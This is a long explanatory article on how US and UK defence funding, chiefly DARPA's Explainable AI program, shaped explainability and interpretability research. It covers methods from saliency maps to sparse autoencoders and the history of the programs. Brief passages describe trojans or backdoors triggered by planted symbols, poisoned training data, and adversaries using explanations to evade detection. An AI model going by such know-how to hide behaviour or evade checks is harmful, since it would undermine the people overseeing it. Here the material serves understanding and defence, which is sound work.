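# How military demand for explainable AI has shaped interpretability research

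## Explainability, interpretability and defence research money

Explainable AI and interpretability are overlapping fields of research on how people can understand what an AI system does and why. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Their millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. This problem matters to armed forces because they want to use these systems where mistakes kill people. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has funded research on it for years, most famously through the Explainable AI program, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2017 to 2021. It is easy to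 show that the Pentagon funded this research, but much harder to establish whether its money and requirements changed what researchers study, partly because "explaining" a model can refer to quite different tasks.

### Two questions about one label

Suppose a network labels vehicles in drone video and marks one as a military truck, with a score of 0.93. An analyst has to decide whether to trust the label and report the truck. The analyst is an operator, meaning a person who uses an AI system's output to do a military task. Anything the system displays to help the operator decide, such as a highlighted patch of the frame or a sentence of justification, is an operator-facing explanation. If the explanation works, the analyst accepts the label when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. This is usually called calibrated reliance, and DARPA calls it "appropriate trust".

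DARPA used a similar example. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) described an analyst searching video for items of interest and illustrated this with two trucks at a loading site. The research was aimed at "an end user", and the questions on the slides were that user's, including "When can I trust you?"

An alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wants to know what computation produced the same label and what else that computation would do. The network may have learned the shape of a truck, or it may have learned that dark rectangles on dirt roads were usually military trucks in the training footage. Either way the score on this frame is 0.93, and the difference only shows when the trucks drive on asphalt. Such shortcuts are common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,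 Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A worse problem is a trojan, or backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger, such as a symbol painted on a roof. Explaining the label on one frame is unlikely to reveal a trojan if the frame doesn't contain its trigger.

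Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Sharkey and colleagues, about thirty researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, say it seeks to explain how a model solves a general class of problems, whereas much research on large networks sought to explain one particular decision. They also describe an older tradition of building models that are readable from the start, such as small decision trees. By their standard, a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

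A single research agenda can cover both explaining a model to its operators and studying its internal mechanisms. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a new program of that name, calls for "operational interpretability", meaning methods that let personnel predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour during missions. DARPA also criticises many current methods for offering only correlational insight, and wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision.

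### Five methods and the access they need

What researchers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. White-box access lets them inspect its weights and internal activity, while black-box access lets them see only inputs and outputs. All five methods below apply to a model after training, without permanently changing it. In this broad sense they are all post-hoc explanations, though many writers reserve the term for saliency maps and surrogate models. The test of each method is faithfulness, the degree to which its explanation describes what caused the output.

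A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected the output, according to some measure. One method computes the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ for every pixel, where s is the truck score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. This derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and the software colours the pixels with the largest values. The method needs white-box access because the calculation runs backwards through every layer. Another method covers patches of the frame one at a time and records how far the score falls, which needs only black-box access. The analyst sees the truck's cab or the road highlighted and draws a conclusion, but Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons for caution. A derivative is a first-order approximation and sometimes a poor one, while covering patches produces images unlike anything in the training data,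 on which the network may behave oddly. They also report a 2018 finding that some gradient methods produce maps that do not depend on the model.

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one, so that people can read the simple one as an explanation. The standard example is LIME, from 2016. For the drone frame, LIME divides the picture into regions, makes many copies with random regions hidden, and collects the network's truck score for each copy. It then fits a linear model g to the network f, essentially by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where z is a copy and the weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of g show how much each region adds to the score. LIME needs only black-box access to the network, and Gunning listed the general idea, which he called "model induction", as one of three routes to explainable models.

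*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) objects to surrogates on principle. It argues that if a surrogate were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the surrogate, so any surrogate in use is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is slightly overstated, because anyone can measure how closely the surrogate g matches the original f on frames not used in the fitting, and a surrogate can be accurate near one frame without being accurate everywhere. The objection still has force, because faithfulness concerns the reasons for an output, and two models can agree on every test frame for different reasons.

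Probes examine a network's internal layers. As a frame passes through the network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether a layer represents the road surface, a researcher collects that layer's activations for several thousand frames, labels each frame as asphalt or dirt, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights pick out a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to "dirt road". Probing requires white-box access to read the activations. It also requires labelled data, so researchers find only concepts they thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it when scoring trucks.

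With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't need to name the concepts in advance. Many researchers think that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. This idea, called superposition, would explain why single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small second network meant to separate the overlapping concepts. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a much longer list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation â from z. Training minimises a quantity such as ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁, in which the first term penalises rebuilding errors and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining nonzero entry corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as wheels or a canvas cover.

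Autoencoders require white-box access, a large sample of activations and considerable computing power, and they lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the rebuilt activations of a 16-million-entry autoencoder back into the language model GPT-4, its performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of the training compute. Autoencoders are still useful for checking other methods. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses them to separate what a probe reads from what drives a model's behaviour.

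Researchers use causal interventions to test what drives a network's behaviour. They run the network on one input, save part of its internal activity, and write that activity into a run on another input. With the drone network, they could take two clips of the same truck, one on dirt and one on asphalt, copy the "dirt road" activity into the asphalt run, and see whether the truck score rises. If it does, the network was using the road. This method requires the most access of the five because the researcher must alter activations during a run. Each test also requires another run of the model, although faster approximations exist. Swapping activity between two clips of trucks shows only what accounts for the difference between them, so it doesn't test the effect of anything the clips share.

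*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that describes internal variables and causal pathways in a way that is localised, built from parts, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. By that standard, saliency maps and linear probes can be useful clues, but they are not mechanistic explanations by themselves. A gradient map uses every weight in the network but only shows the analyst where to look, so white-box access alone does not make a method mechanistic.

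### How defence money reaches researchers

The Pentagon classifies its research and development spending by type of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the total for fiscal year 2025 at $143.7 billion, and the department accounted for half of all federal research and development the year before. The breakdown below combines the primer with the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

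| Code | Kind of work | FY2025, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research, with no specific application in mind | 2.5 |
| 6.2 | Applied research, aimed at a recognised need | 6.3 |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development, up to field experiments | about 10.2 |
| 6.4 | Advanced components and prototypes | 36.0 |
| 6.5 | Development of particular systems | 24.5 |
| 6.7 | Improvements to systems already in use | 51.8 |

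The Pentagon calls codes 6.1 to 6.3 "science and technology", and academic work on explanation would normally fall there. Basic research is less than 2% of the total, but universities depend on it out of proportion to its size. The Pentagon spends nearly half of its basic research budget at universities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021).

The boundary between basic and applied research is less clear than the codes suggest. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) assembled 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. One call, for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, invites "blue sky" work without specific products in mind but requires that it relate to long-term national security needs. Widder and colleagues conclude that such calls steer basic research towards military ends while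 letting researchers think of it as neutral. Their evidence supports the claim about the calls better than the claim about the researchers, because they picked documents for close reading instead of counting, and a call shows what an agency hoped to fund, not what anyone did with the grant.

Some of this money goes out through the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force. DARPA instead draws on a defence-wide account. It typically defines a problem, invites bids, funds several competing teams for a few years, tests their work and then closes the program. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA) does much the same for the intelligence agencies. Money can pass through an intermediary before it reaches a laboratory, so anyone tracing it needs to know the intermediary's name as well as the sponsor's. In AI Forge, which the National Science Foundation and the federal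 Center for AI Standards and Innovation run jointly with DARPA, universities receive 12-month awards as subcontractors of a non-profit called Riverside Research, according to GovSignals.

Small companies have their own source of federal research money, the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programs. Across all federal agencies, these programs have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 firms since 1982, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). Congress let the programs' authority lapse for six months, then renewed it in April 2026 until September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

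Finally, the Pentagon buys finished or nearly finished systems. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which contracts with commercial technology firms, gave Scale AI the main contract for Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning (The Washington Times, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* describes agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others for use on classified work. Such systems are already used in combat. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a Palantir platform, in Operation Epic Fury. A purchase pays for interpretability research only indirectly, if the customer asks for explanations and the vendor has to develop them. It can also determine what can be studied afterwards, since a customer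 who gets only inputs and outputs can use saliency by masking, or a surrogate, and very little else from the list above.

### What "shaped" could mean

The strongest claim is that defence money paid for work that would not otherwise have happened. DARPA argues this for AI Forge, saying that industry underfunds the problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. A good test would compare researchers who narrowly won an award with researchers who narrowly lost, but losing proposals are seldom public. An alternative is to check whether the winners worked on the subject before the award and whether they dropped it when the money stopped. Dates can also rule out some claims. LIME appeared in 2016 and Gunning's schedule had DARPA's program starting in 2017, so the program cannot have paid for LIME's invention, though other grants may have. Companies and philanthropies are also possible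 funders. Sharkey and colleagues include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they wrote their review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy.

Funding can also change how researchers describe their field and its purpose, even if every project would have gone ahead without it. Afroogh and colleagues credit DARPA with pushing post-hoc methods into the mainstream under the name XAI. Their own paper is evidence for this claim, because they attack the field but still adopt DARPA's definition of its goal as user trust, ten years after Gunning's briefing. A wider test would check whether distinctive phrases from the calls for proposals appear in papers before or after the calls. The results could mislead because the European Union also adopted its data protection law in 2016. Many people read that law as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions, so a surge in papers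 after that year has at least two possible causes. Influence also runs in both directions. Widder and colleagues describe agencies writing researchers' current interests into their calls, so a shared phrase may have started in a university. There may also be no single military vocabulary to trace, since Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, argue that the services and agencies have no common way to talk about AI.

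Funders also influence research less visibly, through the tests they set. Gunning's proposed measures included users' ratings of an explanation, their ability to predict the system, their performance on a task and whether their trust was appropriate. A method could do well on most of these while misdescribing the model. Judging methods by causal intervention would promote different methods and different researchers. Something similar happened in language research, where the Pentagon's move from patient funding to benchmarks changed both the direction and the culture of the field, according to work that Widder and colleagues cite. One could look for the same effect in interpretability by recording how papers evaluate their methods each year and comparing papers from inside and outside the defence programs.

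Defence money also influences the field through the people it trains, which is the influence easiest to miss. Grants pay for doctoral students, who then move on to other work. The Vannevar Bush call lists training students "for the defense workforce" among its aims, and Widder and colleagues report that 42% of research funding at Carnegie Mellon University comes from the Pentagon. Tracing this influence means following careers instead of papers, ideally against a comparison group whose training had civilian funding, because talented students would probably have found a grant somewhere. A researcher who learned to run user studies on a DARPA project and now studies the internals of language models at a company would count as a product of defence money in this sense, but would not appear in any tally of defence-funded papers on mechanistic interpretability.

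## DARPA's Explainable AI program and the military projects before it

US defence agencies were paying for research on explanation by 1979, almost four decades before DARPA's Explainable AI program began. The systems of that period used knowledge that programmers wrote out by hand, usually as if-then rules, rather than neural networks. Anyone could read what a program had done, but it was harder to give a user a good reason for it. DARPA treated this work as the predecessor of its own, and Gunning, who created the program, cited several of these older projects in the August 2016 call for proposals.

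### Explaining hand-written rules

An expert system gives a specialist's advice by applying rules that people have written down. MYCIN, the best-known early example, diagnosed infections. Its designers at Stanford thought doctors would reject advice they couldn't understand, so they let doctors respond to any of its questions by typing WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule it was trying to apply. Rule 543, for instance, covers bacterial meningitis when there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. If the patient takes corticosteroids, the rule lists E. coli as a possible cause with a weight of 0.4, Klebsiella with 0.2 and Pseudomonas with 0.1.

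*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes an attempt to teach medical students with these rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. Nothing in MYCIN recorded why steroids should point to those bacteria. Nor could the program explain why it checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the clauses in that order without recording the reason. Sometimes the true explanation was useless to a student. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might consider one disease before another only because of how someone had numbered the rules. These explanations faithfully listed the steps the program took, but a student could not learn medicine from them. Clancey wanted to add the missing justifications. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey called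 them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule without proving it correct.

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research funded this medical research through its Personnel and Training Research Programs, under a contract worth $396,325. The choice of students as the audience suited an office concerned with training. The same contract supported *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983), which examined how a system can explain its strategy, meaning the order in which it pursues its goals.

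*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system, built with a National Institutes of Health grant, that both created medical advice programs and explained them. DARPA then paid for the larger project that followed at the same institute, Explainable Expert Systems, as part of its Strategic Computing Initiative, according to *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore). A civilian health agency therefore backed this line of research before DARPA did, which counts against any claim that it existed only because of military demand.

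The project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes a prototype built for DARPA that advised programmers on improving Lisp code. An ordinary expert system would contain a rule such as "replace setq with setf" (two commands that assign values) but could not justify it. In the new framework, developers stated general facts and principles, such as that setf works on a wider class of variables than setq and that more general commands make code easier to maintain. The software derived its advice from these and stored each step, so that it could retrace its reasoning when a programmer asked why. Paris concedes that some programmers would disagree with the advice about setf, and argues that they especially need to see the reasoning. This is close to the idea of calibrated reliance, although the users here were programmers and only the quality of their code was at stake.

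### Simulated pilots and soldiers

In the 1990s researchers turned to explaining the behavior of computer-controlled forces in battle simulations. The armed forces used these simulations to train people and to evaluate tactics and weapons, so they needed to know whether a simulated pilot made decisions as a real one would. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) presented Debrief, a system that let users question a simulated fighter pilot after a mission. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, and the Naval Research Laboratory supported the work.

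When a user asks, for example, why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief restores the pilot's working memory from just before the decision, including facts such as "the other aircraft is hostile" and "the rules of engagement permit an attack". It reruns the decision to check that the result is the same. It then deletes facts one at a time and reruns the decision after each deletion. If a deletion changes the result, the deleted fact goes into the explanation. For the weapons decision, this took seven altered runs, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it mattered. The user can then select one of those facts and ask why the pilot believed it.

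Debrief therefore tested explanations by causal intervention long before anyone did so with large neural networks. Its task was easier because every fact in the simulated pilot's memory already had a name, whereas researchers working on a neural network first have to find something meaningful to delete. Deleting one fact at a time can miss cases in which either of two facts would have been enough. Johnson notes that Debrief could also miss decisions that depended on something being absent. Fighter pilots from the Naval Reserve tried the system, and Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for validating the simulated pilot and building confidence in it, but gives no figures. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs.

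In *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), Taylor, Knudsen and Holt took a different approach to explaining the same simulated pilot. They thought Debrief was too closely tied to one kind of agent and slowed the agent down. Their explainer was separate from the agent and reconstructed its reasoning from logs, design notes and knowledge of air combat. It could work with many kinds of agent, but they accepted that this left it "a step removed from the internals". Gunning made much the same trade-off ten years later when he recommended black-box methods to DARPA's bidders because they would work on almost any machine learning system.

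The name "Explainable AI" also predates DARPA's program. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used it, with the abbreviation XAI, for one feature of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which the player is a captain in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. The software breaks the captain's orders to platoons into tasks for squads, four-soldier teams and individuals, so it can be hard to see how a soldier's action follows from an order. The designers worried that trainees would think their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for their own failures.

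The game therefore logs thousands of events during a mission. In the review afterwards, the trainee can replay the battle, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon. The questions cover the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, number of soldiers and remaining ammunition, but the trainee can't ask why the platoon acted as it did. The designers had stored the steps of each task but not the reasons for them, so the system couldn't explain why a platoon should secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN more than twenty years earlier.

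Early versions also explained the behaviour of squads and four-soldier teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed those explanations, partly to keep the captain's attention on the platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Removing them was defensible in a training game, since a captain might pick up bad tactics, but it also denied trainees explanations that had revealed real faults in the system. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, and 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, but the published results did not mention the explanations. Van Lent and colleagues therefore had no direct evidence that the feature helped anyone, and planned a separate evaluation.

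The Army kept funding the idea. *Explaining Intelligent Behavior in Military Simulations for Analysis and Tutoring*, by Van Lent, Core and colleagues, describes a successor for analysts, trainees and instructors, with a master list of more than a hundred types of question. The users in all these defence-funded projects were learning, teaching, programming or checking a simulation. In 2016 DARPA had in mind a situation none of them faced, in which users must decide during a real operation whether to act on a machine's output.

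### What DARPA asked for

DARPA formulated the Explainable AI program in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers before it published the call, according to a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, who helped run or evaluate the program. They write that deep learning had begun to outperform older methods while becoming harder to understand, and that several techniques for explaining it had just appeared. The call set the goal of letting end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning defined the end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and so needs to know the reasons for them. The definition covered intelligence analysts, as well as test operators deciding how to use a new autonomous system in future missions.

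At the briefing for bidders, Gunning set out six things that this user would want to know:

- why the system did what it did
- why it didn't do something else
- when it succeeds
- when it fails
- when to trust it
- how to correct an error

A question about why the system did something concerns one decision, and a highlighted image might answer it. Knowing when the system fails requires a general picture of its behaviour, which is much closer to what an alignment researcher wants. Gunning was least ambitious about correcting errors. In the slides, this is something the program would "perhaps" achieve, and teams would earn only "extra credit" for it in the evaluation.

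The call named two test areas. In data analysis, a system would learn to pick out events of interest in video, images and text, and would explain each recommendation to the analyst deciding whether to report it. In autonomy, a system would learn by trial and error to fly a simulated drone or control another simulated vehicle. After the mission, it would explain its behaviour in the kind of review that Full Spectrum Command had used, and an operator would decide which tasks to give it next.

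Gunning suggested three technical strategies, while leaving bidders free to propose others:

- Deep explanation meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people could understand, or training a second network to produce explanations of the first.
- Interpretable models meant using other kinds of machine learning with a readable structure, such as short lists of rules or models of cause and effect.
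- Model induction meant fitting a surrogate to any finished model, as LIME does.

These strategies leave much room for unfaithful explanations. Gunning noted that a second network might explain the first without anyone identifying what the first had learned. For model induction, the call proposed using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. In an illustration from Gunning's later program update, a system labels a bird as a downy woodpecker and adds that it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. That may be true of the bird even if the network recognised it by the bark in the background. DARPA's user-based measures would detect an unfaithful explanation like this only indirectly, if users who believed it then predicted the system's mistakes badly.

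The call also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning wrote of an "inherent tension" between the two, with deep learning usually the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees the reverse. A chart in the briefing arranged about a dozen methods according to this trade-off, but the explainability axis was labeled "notional", and nobody had measured the positions. The assumption still affected the program's design, because DARPA wanted a portfolio of methods from which a developer could choose more accuracy or more explainability as the job required.

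DARPA also required each development team to include one group in machine learning and another in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The call ruled out grants, offering contracts and similar agreements instead, and the schedule required working software. A researcher who wanted only to analyse the inside of a network, without building an interface or testing it with users, would have had trouble writing a winning bid.

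### Eleven teams and what they cost

Eleven development teams and a psychology team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition began work in May 2017. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The table lists the development teams from Gunning's November 2017 update.

| Lead organisation | Planned approach | Test area |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Extra networks that explain hidden parts of a deep network, and networks built from modules | Both |
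| Charles River Analytics | A causal model, learned by experimenting on the trained system | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Deep networks combined with grammar-like graphs and logic | Both |
| Oregon State University | Deep learning inside structured programs, with explanations for test pilots | Autonomy |
| PARC | Deep networks linked to a model of human thinking | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | New methods for explainable trial-and-error learning | Autonomy |
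| SRI International | Networks that show which evidence they attended to | Data analysis |
| Raytheon BBN | Labels for individual neurons, heat maps and written arguments | Data analysis |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models instead of deep networks | Data analysis |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Data analysis |
| Rutgers University | Training examples chosen to teach users how a model behaves | Data analysis |

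In his briefing, Gunning had estimated that a team would cost roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. If all eleven teams received amounts in that range for four years, the total was between $35.2 million and $88 million. This estimate is based on planning figures rather than records of payments, and it leaves out the psychology team, the evaluator and DARPA's own costs. Even the upper figure is only $22 million a year, less than 1% of the Pentagon's basic research budget for fiscal year 2025. The money spread widely, however, because most teams were partnerships. PARC's team included researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh, Michigan and the US Military Academy at West Point.

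Gunning's update lists six of the eleven teams under deep explanation, so the program funded research on what happens inside neural networks. The Raytheon BBN team, for example, included MIT researchers who worked on network dissection, which labels neurons by what they respond to. According to the web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey joined the psychology team, which connected the program to the older research.

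Few of the test problems were military, and the main exception was the drone simulator. Teams planned to answer questions about photographs and films, recognise activities in cooking videos, analyse Twitter posts, and play StarCraft and Minecraft. The goal of helping an operator came from military demand, but the data came mostly from public datasets and games that academic researchers already used. The results were therefore easy to publish and reuse, but it was unclear whether they would hold for an analyst working with real surveillance footage.

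### How the plan changed

The original schedule reserved the program's last thirty months for "Comparative Evaluations", in which every team would test its system on common problems and the Naval Research Laboratory would measure how well each system performed and explained itself. Gunning's November 2017 update still listed candidates for these problems. By 2019, the development teams were assessing their own systems within a framework provided by the evaluator (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, 2019). The 2021 retrospective confirms that DARPA gave up the common problems because the managers came to think they would learn more from a variety of approaches in many domains.

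The evaluators created an "explanation scoring system" for the final year instead. Despite its name, it scored the design of each team's user study, including the task, choice of participants, hypothesis and analysis. This probably improved the experiments, but it left the program unable to show which of its three strategies explained best, since the teams had different models, tasks and users. The largest program on the subject therefore gave later researchers no direct comparison between surrogate models and modified neural networks.

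The psychology team also had to lower its aims. DARPA had asked it to summarise existing theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model and check that model against the teams' results. A working model would have predicted how well an explanation would serve a user without an experiment. The managers wrote in 2021 that this had been "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation changes a user's picture of the system, and how that picture affects performance and trust. These models helped the teams design user studies, but the teams still had to run the studies.

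The managers also became less sure of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They had built the program around it but no longer treated it as inherent. They reported evidence from the program that explainability can improve performance, though the article gives no measurements. Their explanation was that a network that has to produce explanations as well as answers receives extra information during training, which may help it learn better internal representations. They added that this may not hold in every case and that much work remained. They had also stopped expecting one method to suit everyone, and compared the problem to a doctor who must explain the same diagnosis to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

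DARPA planned from the start for the program to produce software that others could use after it ended. In its call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, a notice on the forum LessWrong, the agency promised toolkits for "transition into defense or commercial applications". The result was the XAI Toolkit, a public website that collects code, papers, reports and lessons from the program. The program's managers expected it to interest anyone who uses AI in operations, but their article did not name a military system that had adopted it. Because the article appeared as the program ended, this omission is little evidence of whether the military used the toolkit later. By contrast, the article reports that one of Gunning's earlier DARPA programs produced the technology behind Apple's Siri, and that the Army adopted another as its command system in Iraq and Afghanistan.

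The retrospective also shows how far the managers were from the concerns of alignment researchers. They recalled that in 2015 the press was full of speculation about superintelligence and an "AI apocalypse". By 2021, they wrote, the apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". We can't infer from one sentence in an editorial what the researchers on eleven teams believed. At least one team worked on a problem that matters for alignment, building a tool to inspect poisoned training data and applying it to a dataset from an IARPA program on trojans. But the sentence fits the program's stated goal, its six questions and its measures of success, which all concern a person deciding how to use a system, not whether the system might be pursuing something its developers did not intend.

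## Funding and requirements outside the United States

Britain is the most useful comparison with DARPA because its Ministry of Defence both funded research on explanation and later wrote rules about it. The research began in 2016 within an alliance with the US Army. The ministry published its principles for military AI in 2022 and a detailed directive in 2024, so these rules cannot have created the original demand. In the European Union, China and South Korea, most of the publicly documented pressure for explanation comes from civilian rules, and the explanations are intended for a quite different audience.

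### A research alliance for coalition warfare

The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence launched the Distributed Analytics and Information Science (DAIS) alliance in September 2016 (Brady, *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence*, 2016). DARPA had published its call for explainable AI only a month earlier. Two governments need more than a month to arrange a five-year program, so DARPA's call is unlikely to have prompted the alliance.

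IBM led a consortium of universities and companies, which worked with scientists from the Army laboratory and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British ministry's research agency. The alliance's final report, DAIS ITA (2021), counts about 70 academic and research staff, about 36 doctoral students and 494 external publications. Explanation was a small part of the alliance's work. The report describes more than 60 results, on subjects such as battlefield networks, data sharing between allies and the structure of terrorist groups, and lists only four under "Trusted AI".

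The alliance wanted explanations because allies share equipment during an operation. A British analyst might have to use an unfamiliar American system, which might still be learning from new data. The alliance wanted such users to reach an appropriate degree of trust rapidly. DARPA described trust in almost the same words, but neither of its two test areas involved systems borrowed from an ally.

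Although the problems were military, the alliance funded basic research and expected its members to publish at selective academic conferences. A panel of British and American experts reviewed the work every year and praised the leadership for keeping participants "largely focused on militarily – and especially coalition – issues", and for encouraging them to turn those issues into basic research problems that good conferences would accept. The panel considered this a rare achievement, whereas Widder and colleagues criticise American defence agencies for steering basic research in this way. Because the panel had seen the work itself, its remarks are better evidence of steering than a call for proposals would be.

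### Who needs which explanation

The alliance's main contribution to the debate on explanation was to ask who an explanation is for. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as information a system provides about the cause of its output, and an interpretation as the understanding someone gains from it. On these definitions, a system is interpretable only to a particular person, to the extent that the person can understand and use what it provides. The paper treats transparency separately, as the amount a system reveals about its internal workings and training data.

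Tomsett and colleagues apply this to six scenarios, including online advertising, a loan application and a bail hearing. In the military scenario, forces from several countries are trying to kill or capture someone. A machine learning system helps them find and recognise the target, a commander decides whether to order the attack, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards. The table gives the six roles in this scenario and the kind of information that matters to each.

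| Role | Person in the scenario | Information that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Military staff and contractors who built the system | Explanations and transparency |
| Operator | Analyst | Explanations, and transparency if needed to ask the system good questions |
| Executor | Mission commander | Explanations |
| Decision-subject | The target, or a person mistaken for the target | Explanations, and sometimes transparency |
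| Data-subject | Other people of interest and their associates | Transparency |
| Examiner | Members of the tribunal | Explanations and transparency |

Tomsett and colleagues use "operator" only for the analyst who works with the system directly, although the commander also uses its output for a military task. The distinction is useful because the commander may see only the analyst's summary of an explanation, and so have no easy way to notice if the analyst misread a saliency map.

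Tomsett and colleagues think transparency is unlikely to matter much to a commander who does not also operate the system. This is reasonable for a commander deciding whether to attack within the next few minutes. It is less convincing for one who must decide before an operation whether to use a system that might contain a trojan. Tomsett and colleagues would leave the search for trojans to the system's creators or an examiner, so the commander would have to rely on someone else's report.

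The interests of these people can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues observe that an enemy would want to know how to avoid detection, and they leave the clash of goals "as an exercise for the reader". If a highlighted image shows that a network recognises military trucks by their cabs, for example, anyone who obtains the image knows which part to cover. Another DAIS project studied how adversaries could use a system's explanations to develop attacks on it. Armed forces therefore have a much stronger reason than banks or hospitals to restrict explanations.

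The tribunal needs to know what the system told the commander at the time. According to Tomsett and colleagues, the system must either store its explanations or be able to generate identical ones later. Regenerating them may be very difficult if the model has kept learning since the attack, because investigators would need the model exactly as it was. Even on the same model, some methods can give somewhat different explanations each time they run. LIME, for example, hides random regions of an image, so investigators would also need a record of which regions it hid.

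Later that year, in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, the same five researchers (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) divided the people interested in explanation into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They borrowed a distinction from software engineering between verification, which checks that a system is built right, and validation, which checks that it is the right system. They argued that developers and theorists mainly want verification and therefore favour explanations drawn from a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists, in their view, care more about what the system does and so value post-hoc explanations, such as similar examples from the training data.

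Their theorists include researchers who try to visualise the features that hidden layers respond to, which makes theorists the closest of the four groups to mechanistic interpretability researchers. So by 2018, researchers with British and American defence funding had already argued that military users and people studying a network's internals want different things. They warned that they might be overgeneralising. They had relied on the literature and their own membership of several of the four groups, and had not surveyed them.

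Preece and colleagues also thought there was "no prospect" of producing intelligible traces of a network's reasoning from the activity of its neurons. Researchers have since worked on almost exactly this problem with sparse autoencoders and causal interventions. The remark helps explain why a funder in 2018 might have considered user-facing explanations the practical choice and work on internal mechanisms unlikely to succeed.

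To avoid building a separate explanation for everyone, Preece and colleagues proposed a single package with layers. Their example is a wildlife camera that labels an animal as a gorilla:

- Traceability, for developers and theorists, is a saliency map of the image.
- Justification, for developers and users, names the highlighted features that belong to a gorilla.
- Assurance, for users and ethicists, consists of comparison images showing that the system does not label people as gorillas.

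Each layer was meant to be linked to the one below it, so that the justification would not be entirely a rationalisation after the fact. This would guard against the plausible but unfaithful sentences that DARPA's call had allowed. But the lowest layer in the example is still a saliency map, and a theorist would learn little from it.

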